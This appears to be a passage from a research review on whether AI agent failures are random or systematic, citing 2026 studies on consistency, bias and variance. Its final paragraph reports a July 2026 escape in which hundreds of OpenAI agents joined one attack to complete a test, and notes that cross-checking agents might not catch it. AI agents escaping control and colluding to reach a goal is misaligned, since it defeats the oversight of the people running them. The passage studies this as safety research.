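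On hard tasks, agents can also be consistently wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found 61 cases of a model behaving consistently on a hard task, 52 of which automatic marking scored as incorrect. The paper counts about 70% of those 52 as genuine cases of committing to a wrong answer. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) had models follow a path through an image and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. Random errors would almost never match like this because there are so many possible sequences.

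*Fork-and-Flush* (2026) offers a hypothesis that could reconcile these findings, namely that results vary most on tasks at the edge of a model's ability. On much easier tasks every run succeeds, and on much harder ones every run fails in the same way. As models improve, the edge moves to harder tasks and the variation moves with it. Each new model would then be erratic on some tasks but dependable on many where its predecessors were erratic.

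The evidence for this is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues expected consistency to be lowest on research tasks of medium difficulty, but for most models it rose or fell steadily as the tasks got harder. Their expectation could still be correct if the tasks were all within a model's ability or all beyond it. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that leading agents were about equally consistent on easy, medium and hard tasks, though it presents the result cautiously.

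### What kind of failure to expect

These results do not support a cap on capability. In the simulation by Susnjak and colleagues, scores stop improving past a threshold, but the real models that Hägele and colleagues tested became more accurate with size at every level of difficulty. METR has also found that agents are succeeding at longer tasks, which could happen even if a growing share of their remaining failures were random.

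Some evidence suggests that improvement gets harder as models grow. On the hardest general-knowledge questions, variance fell more slowly than bias as the Qwen3 models grew, so variance became the main obstacle to further improvement. Averaging can reduce variance, but halving it takes twice as many attempts.

If long tasks lead to more random failures, many of those failures will resemble industrial accidents. The team's blog post gives the hypothetical example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. Redundancy is well suited to such failures, as long as someone can compare several attempts before anything irreversible happens. That may not be possible when an agent is partway through changing a live database.

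Hägele and colleagues expect a different kind of failure when developers reward the wrong thing in training. A more capable model will then pursue that thing more consistently, and bias will make up most of the error. They think their own tasks were largely free of this problem, so their experiments cannot show how common it will be. They conclude that research on badly chosen training goals has become relatively more important.

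The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was closer to this second kind of failure, since hundreds of them joined the same attack to complete their assigned test. Comparing one agent's behaviour with another's might not have revealed anything wrong.
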